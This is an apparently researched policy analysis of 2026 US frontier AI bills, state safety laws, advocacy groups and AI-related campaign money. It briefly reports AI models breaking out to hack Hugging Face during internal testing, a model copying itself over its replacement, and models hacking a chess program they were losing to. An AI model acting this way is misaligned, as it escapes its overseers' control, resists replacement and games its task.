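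Bullock thinks the power to write detailed rules is the draft's biggest advantage over the state laws. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with S.B. 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California can't realistically demand a better one, but under the draft the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. He also worries that auditors in Illinois will compete to be the most lenient, since the companies choose and pay them. A federal licence would discourage this because an auditor could lose it.

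The proposal is weakest after an audit finds problems. A developer could be fined for failing to hire an auditor or for refusing access to its records, but Bullock finds no clear penalty for one that meets both requirements and then ignores the auditor's advice. Trahan's office told critics that it might fix this.

Most of the opposition was about state law. The draft would override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said this included the three frontier laws, a California law on summaries of training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock expects courts to apply the phrase to more than the three frontier laws, so he opposed passing the draft as written. House Democrats' own commission on AI also judged the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

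### Whether the June audit is stricter than European law

Dunne argues the June draft would be more burdensome than the EU's AI Act, because the draft requires an independent assessment while a European manufacturer can declare its own product compliant. If he is right, the United States was close to proposing the strictest rules in the world.

But self-declaration is part of the AI Act's rules for high-risk products. Frontier models fall under the separate rules for general-purpose AI, which Dunne mentions only as a "special carve-out". The proper comparison is with those rules and the accompanying Code of Practice.

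Dunne is still partly right on that comparison. The European Code's requirement for outside evaluators has broad exceptions. The June draft would require every large developer to keep a licensed auditor, and the sponsors' summary lists no exceptions.

However, the American auditor would mainly assess the company's framework and procedures, while the European evaluators examine the model. Dunne treats the American assessment as a check before a product reaches the market, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes "ongoing assessments", which needn't delay any particular release. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, a power the June draft would not have given anyone. The draft was therefore stricter than the EU about who does the checking but less strict about what can follow from a bad result.

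### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part of their draft on frontier models as a separate bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
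- A large developer would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and have a yearly audit of its compliance.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over three years. Counting spending makes sense because AI companies raise huge sums before they sell much. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in development spending would not face California's main duties, but the FRONTIER Act would treat it as large.

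The bill's top tier, however, covers fewer companies than the June draft did. The draft would have required an assessment of safeguards at a company with $2 billion in revenue. The bill would require only the audit of whether that company keeps its own promises, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those promises.

The assessor's standard is also strange. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the standard allows more danger from more useful models. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

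If the bill works as its summary describes, it would have handled the Hugging Face hack in July better than California's law did. California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill's summary lists it without that condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack.

The biggest addition since June is a power to stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would have several steps:

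1. The secretary could issue a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding.
3. The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court.

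Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a month of defiance would cost as much as the EU's maximum fine:

$10 million × 30 = $300 million

The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from another request like the one OpenAI got over GPT-5.6, though officials could still make one by citing a different security concern.

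The bill would override less state law than the June draft. It would override only state rules on frontier developers' transparency, outside checking and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

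The sponsors dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for employees to report incidents but doesn't stop employers from firing those who use it. Bullock had already thought the June version weak because it protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. California's whistleblower section might survive, because it falls outside the three subjects on which the bill would override state law.

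The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. It was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a much simpler bill on the same day. It would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those models. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order a company to use that ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

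The kill-switch bill would have done little about the hack that drew attention to it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the shutdown power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. OpenAI's models did their damage during an internal test, and nobody died. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but it also sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophe.

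The two bills also conflict, because the Kill Switch Act would give the homeland security secretary a power that the FRONTIER Act seems to reserve for the commerce secretary. Legislators could settle this with one sentence, but they would have to decide which department should be in charge. The bills otherwise work together quite well, because an order to stop a model is more useful if the company has built a reliable way to obey it.

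### The Senate talks

By September, three senators were negotiating a bill of their own: the majority leader, John Thune; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan, who draws on a Reuters report, they were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

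A duty of care is broader than a duty to follow a framework, because a court could find that a company had not been careful enough even if it had followed its framework completely. But developers might not know what the duty requires until a court rules, possibly years later.

The government could also block the release of a model that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. This goes further than Order 14409, which disclaims any power to require a permit. It may also go further than the FRONTIER Act, depending on how dangerous a model would have to be for the government to block it. The negotiators had not settled how much power to give the government, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

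The July incident doesn't obviously explain what the senators were discussing. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, while the summer's incidents all involved hacking. He also didn't treat the matter as an emergency, having cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

### The November proposals

Two House proposals on 19 November rejected the override of state law. Trahan set out revisions to the FRONTIER Act and now wants the federal standard to be a minimum that states may exceed. She had accepted a broad override in June and a narrow one in July.

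On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks and civil penalties. The act would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

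Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy said it would let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Her support is notable because the White House had opposed a Utah bill on AI transparency and child safety earlier in the year. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and committees for advice on the text, so many of its details could change.

### What came before July

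Putting the dates next to each other makes it easier to see what the incidents could have caused.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or disclosure | Proposal or official action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos | |
| 4 June | | Great American AI Act draft |
| 12 June | | Export controls on Anthropic's models |
| 25 June | | House committee approves a bill on CAISI |
| 13 July | | Date on the draft of the Kill Switch Act |
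| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in | |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Date on the summary of the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July | | Introduction of both House bills |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three cases | |
| 4 August | UK AISI reports a case from its own testing | |
| September | Anthropic reports a fourth case | Hawley's investigation and news of the Senate talks |
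| 19 November | | SAFE AI Act outline and Trahan's revisions |

The Great American AI Act came out six weeks before the July incident, so it can't have been a response to it. The bill to put CAISI into law also predates the incident. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Obernolte called the sum insufficient but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had also proposed compulsory testing by the NSA.

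The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first spoke publicly about the hack, although the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility. California's S.B. 1047 had already included a shutdown duty in 2024. The hack probably brought the bill far more attention. Lieu said in August that the hacks were adding urgency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

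It is harder to judge how far incidents drove the FRONTIER Act. One of its sponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the bill's summary is dated the same day as OpenAI's disclosure and already describes the whole bill. The sponsors are very unlikely to have devised its three tiers of duties and licensing system in a day.

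The federal action against Anthropic is a more likely inspiration for the emergency power than the hack, although the hack could also have inspired it because the power is new since June. Bullock complained that officials had improvised a response under laws not designed for AI, with no due process for the company. The bill's provisions for notice, a hearing, expiry dates and court review seem designed to address that complaint. If so, the government's conduct shaped the bill as much as the models' conduct did.

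The hack's clearest effect on the text of the FRONTIER Act is a proposed addition, which the sponsors had not made by late August. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models because of the hack and was pushing for a committee session in September. Incidents may well have influenced the SAFE AI Act too, since Jacobs and Beyer both cited them and all the main disclosures came before the outline. But the act's main parts were already familiar from California and Illinois.

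Mythos explains the first proposals better than the events of July do, and Trahan's account supports this. But Obernolte had already spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws, and Mythos seems to have persuaded one to do so. His interest in a federal law came at least partly from those state laws, which were the product of years of argument.

The effects of incidents and arguments are also hard to separate. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards. Legislators learned what the incidents meant partly from people who had already been worried and had proposals ready. Without that earlier work, Congress might have sent a few angry letters about the hack without proposing a bill.

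So far the incidents have affected what members of Congress propose more than what they pass. The CAISI bill got its committee vote a month before the hack became public, and the FRONTIER Act still hadn't had one two months after the hack became public.

### What Democratic control can change

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed expires. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes in the next Congress, so proposals that leave state laws in place should have a better chance of reaching the floor.

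Passing a bill into law is harder than proposing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and President Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

The Democrats' new majority is more useful for blocking bills than for passing them. They can stop a broad override of state AI laws by not bringing it to a vote. To enact federal safety duties, they need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to overcome a veto, and Trump's top priority for an AI law is a single national rule.

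One possible deal would give up state rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects, which Bullock thinks would be very reasonable. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to that. The November proposals offer Trump much less, because companies would have new federal duties and still face stricter state ones. Democrats may be asking for more now so that they can concede something later, but if they insist that federal rules be only a minimum, Trump has little reason to sign. They could also attach AI rules to a bill he can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill, though he might still negotiate over them.

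Investigations don't need the president's agreement. Democratic chairs will be able to call hearings and, under their committees' rules, subpoena documents from AI companies. They could ask for the details that Hawley says OpenAI left out. They could also ask the administration for its unpublished testing framework, although the White House might resist and a court fight could take years. Hawley will lose his chair when his party loses the majority, so whether his investigation continues will depend partly on the Democrats.

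The Senate can also reorganise itself without approval from the president or the House. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a new Senate committee for AI. The work is currently spread across several committees. The Commerce Committee oversees CAISI, Hawley has been investigating OpenAI through a subcommittee on disaster management, and Warner, who proposed NSA testing, is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. A single committee could hire specialist staff and consider hacking, biological weapons and loss of control together.

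However, a new committee would take power from existing ones. Commerce would have the most to lose, just as its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, is in line to become chair. Senators might also spend months arguing over which committee controls which subject, delaying the bills. A new committee might end the current confusion if it could send bills to the full Senate, but if it could only investigate, Commerce and the others would still write the law.

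## How far researchers and advocacy groups shaped the rules

By the summer of 2026, safety advocates, including researchers, campaigners and a few state legislators, had spent years working out what a law on frontier AI might contain. They mostly supplied the ideas that politicians later used, but they had less influence over the final laws, because they found it much easier to get a clause into a bill than to keep it there.

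### The main participants

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has been involved at nearly every stage. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. CSIS describes him as a vocal supporter of California's S.B. 1047. Shortly after the veto of that bill, he began chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice. He also led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries.

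The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, organised the best-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored S.B. 1047. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and now grades companies on safety. Encode, a youth-led group founded in California, co-sponsored S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation works mainly in Washington and joined the September 2026 letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards.

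State legislators Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York turned these ideas into bills. Bores, a computer scientist in the State Assembly who later ran for Congress, sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes.

### How ideas reached legislators

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill. A sponsor usually helps write the text, finds witnesses and organises support. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored S.B. 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Sponsorship is the most direct channel of influence because a sponsor can propose exact wording. But according to a CalMatters transcript, Encode's Adam Billen told the committee in September 2025 that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's office and stakeholders.

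Expert reports can persuade people who distrust campaigners. After vetoing S.B. 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener said the group included one of the most vocal opponents of S.B. 1047. The report, published in June 2025, compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

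The report changed S.B. 53. For the first half of 2025, the bill contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the transparency rules after the report came out. But the California Chamber of Commerce cited the report's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size when it criticized the bill's revenue test.

Safety researchers also shaped what legislators read before they voted. The committee's staff analysis quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and borrows the "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's international report. The analysis also describes experiments in which one model tried to copy itself over its replacement and others hacked a chess program they were losing to. A legislator who knew nothing about AI would have learned about loss of control largely from people who worry about it,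 although the analysis mentions that experts disagree about the risk.

Advocates have less room to make their case in testimony. Witnesses at the committee's July 2025 hearing had two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Steve Newman, who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, argued that developers don't understand their own systems well enough to predict when catastrophic risks will appear. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for S.B. 1047, supported Wiener's new bill but told him to spend the next two months settling his differences with its opponents.

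Some advocates have gone into government. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the research group whose evaluation team became METR. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays for technology specialists to spend a year or more in congressional offices and federal agencies. People in these positions can affect details that outside campaigners never see, so their influence is hard to trace.

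Open letters mostly draw attention to a problem. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made the worry harder to dismiss. The California committee was still citing it more than two years later. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause, which no government imposed.

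Grants pay for much of this work. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff at RAND, a large research institute, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. That year RAND received more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most state bills still use the order's compute threshold, so any influence on that threshold could have outlasted the order. But RAND's involvement doesn't show that the foundation chose what went into the order.

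### The fight over audits

Third-party audits are the best test of what advocates could achieve, because bill after bill proposed them and industry groups kept opposing them. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance with the bill. Newsom's stated objections were about which models the bill covered and how people used them, so his veto is weak evidence about audits.

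S.B. 53 did not require audits until July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed them and Wiener agreed. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They also thought independent audits of energy companies could have changed the course of the climate crisis if they had started early enough.

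The committee relied on the California Report, but the report recommended that outsiders evaluate the models directly. The committee's audit would instead have tested whether a company followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. Thousands of outsiders could take part in evaluating models, with more varied backgrounds than a company's staff and no commercial ties to the developer. An auditor that the developer hires once a year to check its paperwork offers few of these advantages.

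Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the July hearing that nobody understood the technology better than its developers. "Creating a cottage industry for auditing doesn't enhance safety," she said. Many industries have outside auditors even though insiders know more, because those insiders may also have reasons to hide things. The lack of experienced auditors was a better objection, which the 2030 start date partly addressed.

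Legislators had removed the audits by September. The committee listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including Newsom's administration, but neither he nor the committee named who had insisted on removing the audits.

Accounts differ on when New York dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state initially passed the requirement, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. In its July analysis, the California committee also described the act as requiring audits. Daylami said at the hearing that the version New York's legislature had passed did not include them. She was probably right, because the committee's footnote links to an earlier version of the bill. If so, the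 requirement was removed before the act reached Governor Hochul, not in her later rewrite.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with one almost identical to S.B. 53. Her version also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" and extended the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final law has the 72-hour deadline but not the ban.

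Audits finally became law in Illinois, despite opposition from the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. The groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. This timing argument was stronger than it had been in California, because Illinois gave auditors about 18 months to prepare, while California would have given them more than four years.

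The Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored S.B. 53, supported the Illinois bill. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, like Bengio, objected to companies grading their own homework. He said many people expected the big accounting firms to do the audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of company secrets responded to concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

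Advocates deserve only part of the credit for the result, because the politics had also changed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, so the trade groups lacked the support of two of the most important companies it would cover. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, co-sponsored it. In a statement quoted by Governing, OpenAI described the bill as a way for states to lead towards a national framework. A company that wants one national rule may accept an audit in Illinois to help get one.

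Auditors had also lost some of their job by then:

| Bill | What the auditor would check | What happened to the audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California S.B. 1047 (2024) | Compliance with the bill's own safety duties | Fell with the governor's veto |
| Early version of New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Compliance with the bill | Removed |
| California S.B. 53 (July 2025) | Compliance with the developer's protocol, and the protocol's clarity | Removed by September 2025 |
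| Illinois S.B. 315 (2026) | Compliance with the developer's framework | Enacted |

Advocates had wanted an audit requirement for years, but the one they won in Illinois is much weaker than the one in S.B. 1047. That bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, so auditors would have had a standard that the company hadn't written. The Illinois audit has no such standard, and the NYU Stern Center warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

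### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection did better, mainly because it places little burden on companies and can greatly help regulators. The California Report noted that existing laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee might see a company release a model without following its own safety policy, which could be dangerous but legal. The report suggested that policymakers consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith.

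S.B. 53's whistleblower protections originally covered contractors as well as employees. The California Chamber of Commerce took no position on the bill when it contained little more than those protections, but later objected that it rewrote an already strong law for a single industry. The Chamber also called "specific and substantial danger" too subjective. Legislators kept the protections for certain employees but removed contractors. According to the committee's September analysis, this excluded hired red-teamers and auditors, who may be the first people outside a company to find something alarming.

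Whistleblower protections followed much the same path as audits, except that California never dropped the protections completely. New York removed them altogether from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity, and Illinois later adopted California's version.

### What opponents won in California

Legislators cut more from S.B. 53 than its provisions on audits and contractors. The committee's September analysis lists 13 significant ways in which they had narrowed the bill to address opposition. They lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer, and let companies send assessments of internal risks confidentially to the state instead of publishing them.

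A change to California's definition of a critical safety incident mattered a lot in 2026. The July version included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a loss of control that damaged property. The final version requires death or injury in both cases. San Francisco Public Press says this turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", and reports that New York made the same change by copying 12 lines of California's text.

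Under the July wording, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face hack to California if the break-in counted as damage to property. That version also required a report when a model first reached a danger threshold in its developer's own safety protocol. OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities could well have qualified. Advocates helped get a law passed, but their opponents removed some of the parts that would have been most useful a year later.

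The list of supporters had 56 entries, including Encode under three names, while nine organisations opposed the bill, either outright or unless it was amended. The opponents still got most of the amendments. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had good reason to care more about the governor's objections than about how many groups supported the bill.

### Who pays the advocates

Critics say that a few rich donors have bought safety advocates far more access than their public support justifies. Politico made this argument in October 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. A legislator might hear similar advice from a fellow, a think tank and a campaign group without realising that one foundation helped fund all three. CSIS also notes that some of the civil society groups working on both the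 EU code and American state bills shared philanthropic funders.

The sums are large by the standards of advocacy groups. The published grants of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, include more than $9 million in general support for the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Another donor, the Omidyar Network, which is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, sent a representative to support S.B. 53 at the September hearing.

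Critics also see a commercial interest, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and strict rules might protect established developers from new rivals. S.B. 53 is a poor example of such protection, because its main duties apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups that might compete with it.

Horizon says it doesn't take policy positions, and its fellows work for the offices that host them. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that donors dictate the fellows' advice, but a foundation can still influence policy by paying for more people who already take a particular risk seriously. However, governments had few staff who understood frontier models, and in 2023 the alternative to funded fellows was often to rely on the developers for expertise.

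Funding also seems to have attracted attention more reliably than it produced laws. S.B. 1047 failed and S.B. 53 lost its audit requirement, which would not have happened if a small network of donors controlled the policy. The criticism of donor influence is more convincing when applied to the agenda, because well-funded groups helped make catastrophic risk the subject of these bills.

### Present harms and uneasy allies

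In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known paper about language models replied to the Future of Life Institute's letter. They argued that it focused on imagined future dangers and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. If legislators have time for only one AI bill, a bill on pandemics and loss of control over models may displace one on discrimination at work.

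S.B. 53 leaves out most of the harms AI already causes. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had encouraged children to commit suicide, and conceded that such a case "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A single child's death falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so a parent could fairly ask why this bill should come first.

But there is little sign that it pushed other bills aside. Two weeks after signing S.B. 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that partly addresses suicide and self-harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and United Kingdom, headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about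 immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The study measured public opinion, though, and bills may still compete for a legislature's limited time.

Many groups concerned with present harms also supported S.B. 53, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy. They could support the bill without all sharing Bengio's fears. Billen, for example, compared AI with unregulated social media, an argument a child-safety group could readily accept.

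The bill also included benefits for some of its allies. Its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, would give researchers and start-ups access to expensive chips, and unions would fill three of the 14 seats on the group planning it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spent nearly all her testimony on the cluster and noted that Stanford had about 300 specialised AI chips while Microsoft had 1.8 million. Her group was a sponsor of the bill, and its main argument at the hearings was about who controls computing power.

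A similar alliance formed in Washington in 2025, when Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media, the AFL-CIO union federation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights all opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They agreed easily because the moratorium threatened laws that each group favored. They would find it harder to agree on a deal in Congress that overrode only the states' rules on frontier AI, since child-safety and civil-rights groups could keep the laws they cared about most while AI safety advocates gave up theirs.

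## How far AI companies and campaign money shaped the rules

Some people think that policy follows what the leading AI companies will accept and what their owners pay for, and that incidents and advocates matter little. The state laws give this view some support. California and New York dropped audits that industry groups opposed, while Illinois required them in a bill that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed. But the companies want different things from Congress, and in 2026 AI money funded campaigns on both sides. The donors who wanted light regulation did badly in the close congressional races they entered.

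### What the companies want from Congress

OpenAI wants Congress to set a national safety standard that replaces state laws. Gao reports that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, thinks a patchwork of state laws is hard to enforce and uses up money that could go to safety research. Under his plan, California, New York and Illinois would pass similar laws, and Congress would then adopt the provisions they share as the national standard.

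The three states did pass similar laws, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done roughly what Lehane wanted next. This is the best example of Congress following a company's plan. But state legislators had coordinated their work themselves, so Lehane may have adopted a process already under way.

Anthropic supports mandatory testing, independent evaluation and giving the government power to block the release of dangerous models. It also opposes any federal law that would remove the states' safety laws without replacing them with something at least as strong.

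Google's plan, from its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, calls for an independent body with industry support and federal oversight to verify voluntary safety audits of frontier models. Congress would separately update existing laws to deal with child safety, copyright and jobs. The plan's weakness is that the audits are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could presumably skip them.

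Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models, so a power to block releases would matter a great deal to them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says open-weight models speed up innovation.

The companies disagree about whether federal law should override state law, whether testing should be mandatory and whether officials should be able to stop a release. Legislators can cite Anthropic in support of a strong bill or OpenAI in support of a single national rule. A company's endorsement is weak evidence that it controls the policy, since almost any serious proposal will have at least one company's support.

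### Safety advocates with a commercial interest

A company can believe in a safety rule and also profit from it. Anthropic wants binding rules partly because they would apply to rivals that take less care. One national law would save OpenAI the cost of complying with many state laws. Nvidia can sell more chips if more people run open models on their own computers.

None of this makes the companies' arguments wrong. One test of a company's sincerity is whether its proposal would hurt its own business. Anthropic's support for a blocking power looks fairly sincere by that measure, since the government had forced two of its models offline in June. But Anthropic might also prefer a statute to another sudden directive.

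People inside one company also disagree. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the campaign network that wants light regulation. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to a super PAC on the other side, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. (A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.)

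### Two campaign networks

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

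Leading the Future followed the model of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* notes that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, had advised the main crypto super PAC. According to the blogger danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the ads praise or attack a candidate on subjects that voters already care about, such as healthcare, rather than trying to persuade them about AI. Other politicians then learn that opposing the industry is politically risky.

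The ads fit this description. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Someone who voted for either man because of those ads wasn't expressing a view on AI regulation.

Public First began a few months later as a counterweight. Two former House members, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Its central organisation is Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. The network also has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

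Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. In June, Public First Action reported raising more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million of Public First Action's total. It apparently gave another $20 million in July, judging by a Reuters report linked in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

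Anthropic stipulated that its money could not pay for elections. This restriction probably limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because a non-profit that covers its other costs with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter.

Announced totals are a poor guide to what a network can spend on candidates. By July, the three super PACs in Leading the Future's network had raised $75.8 million, according to the tracker run by Citation Needed, a newsletter. That is far below the announced figure:

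$140 million − $75.8 million ≈ $64 million

Some of the difference may be pledges, and some may be held by affiliates such as Build American AI, a non-profit that can keep its donors private.

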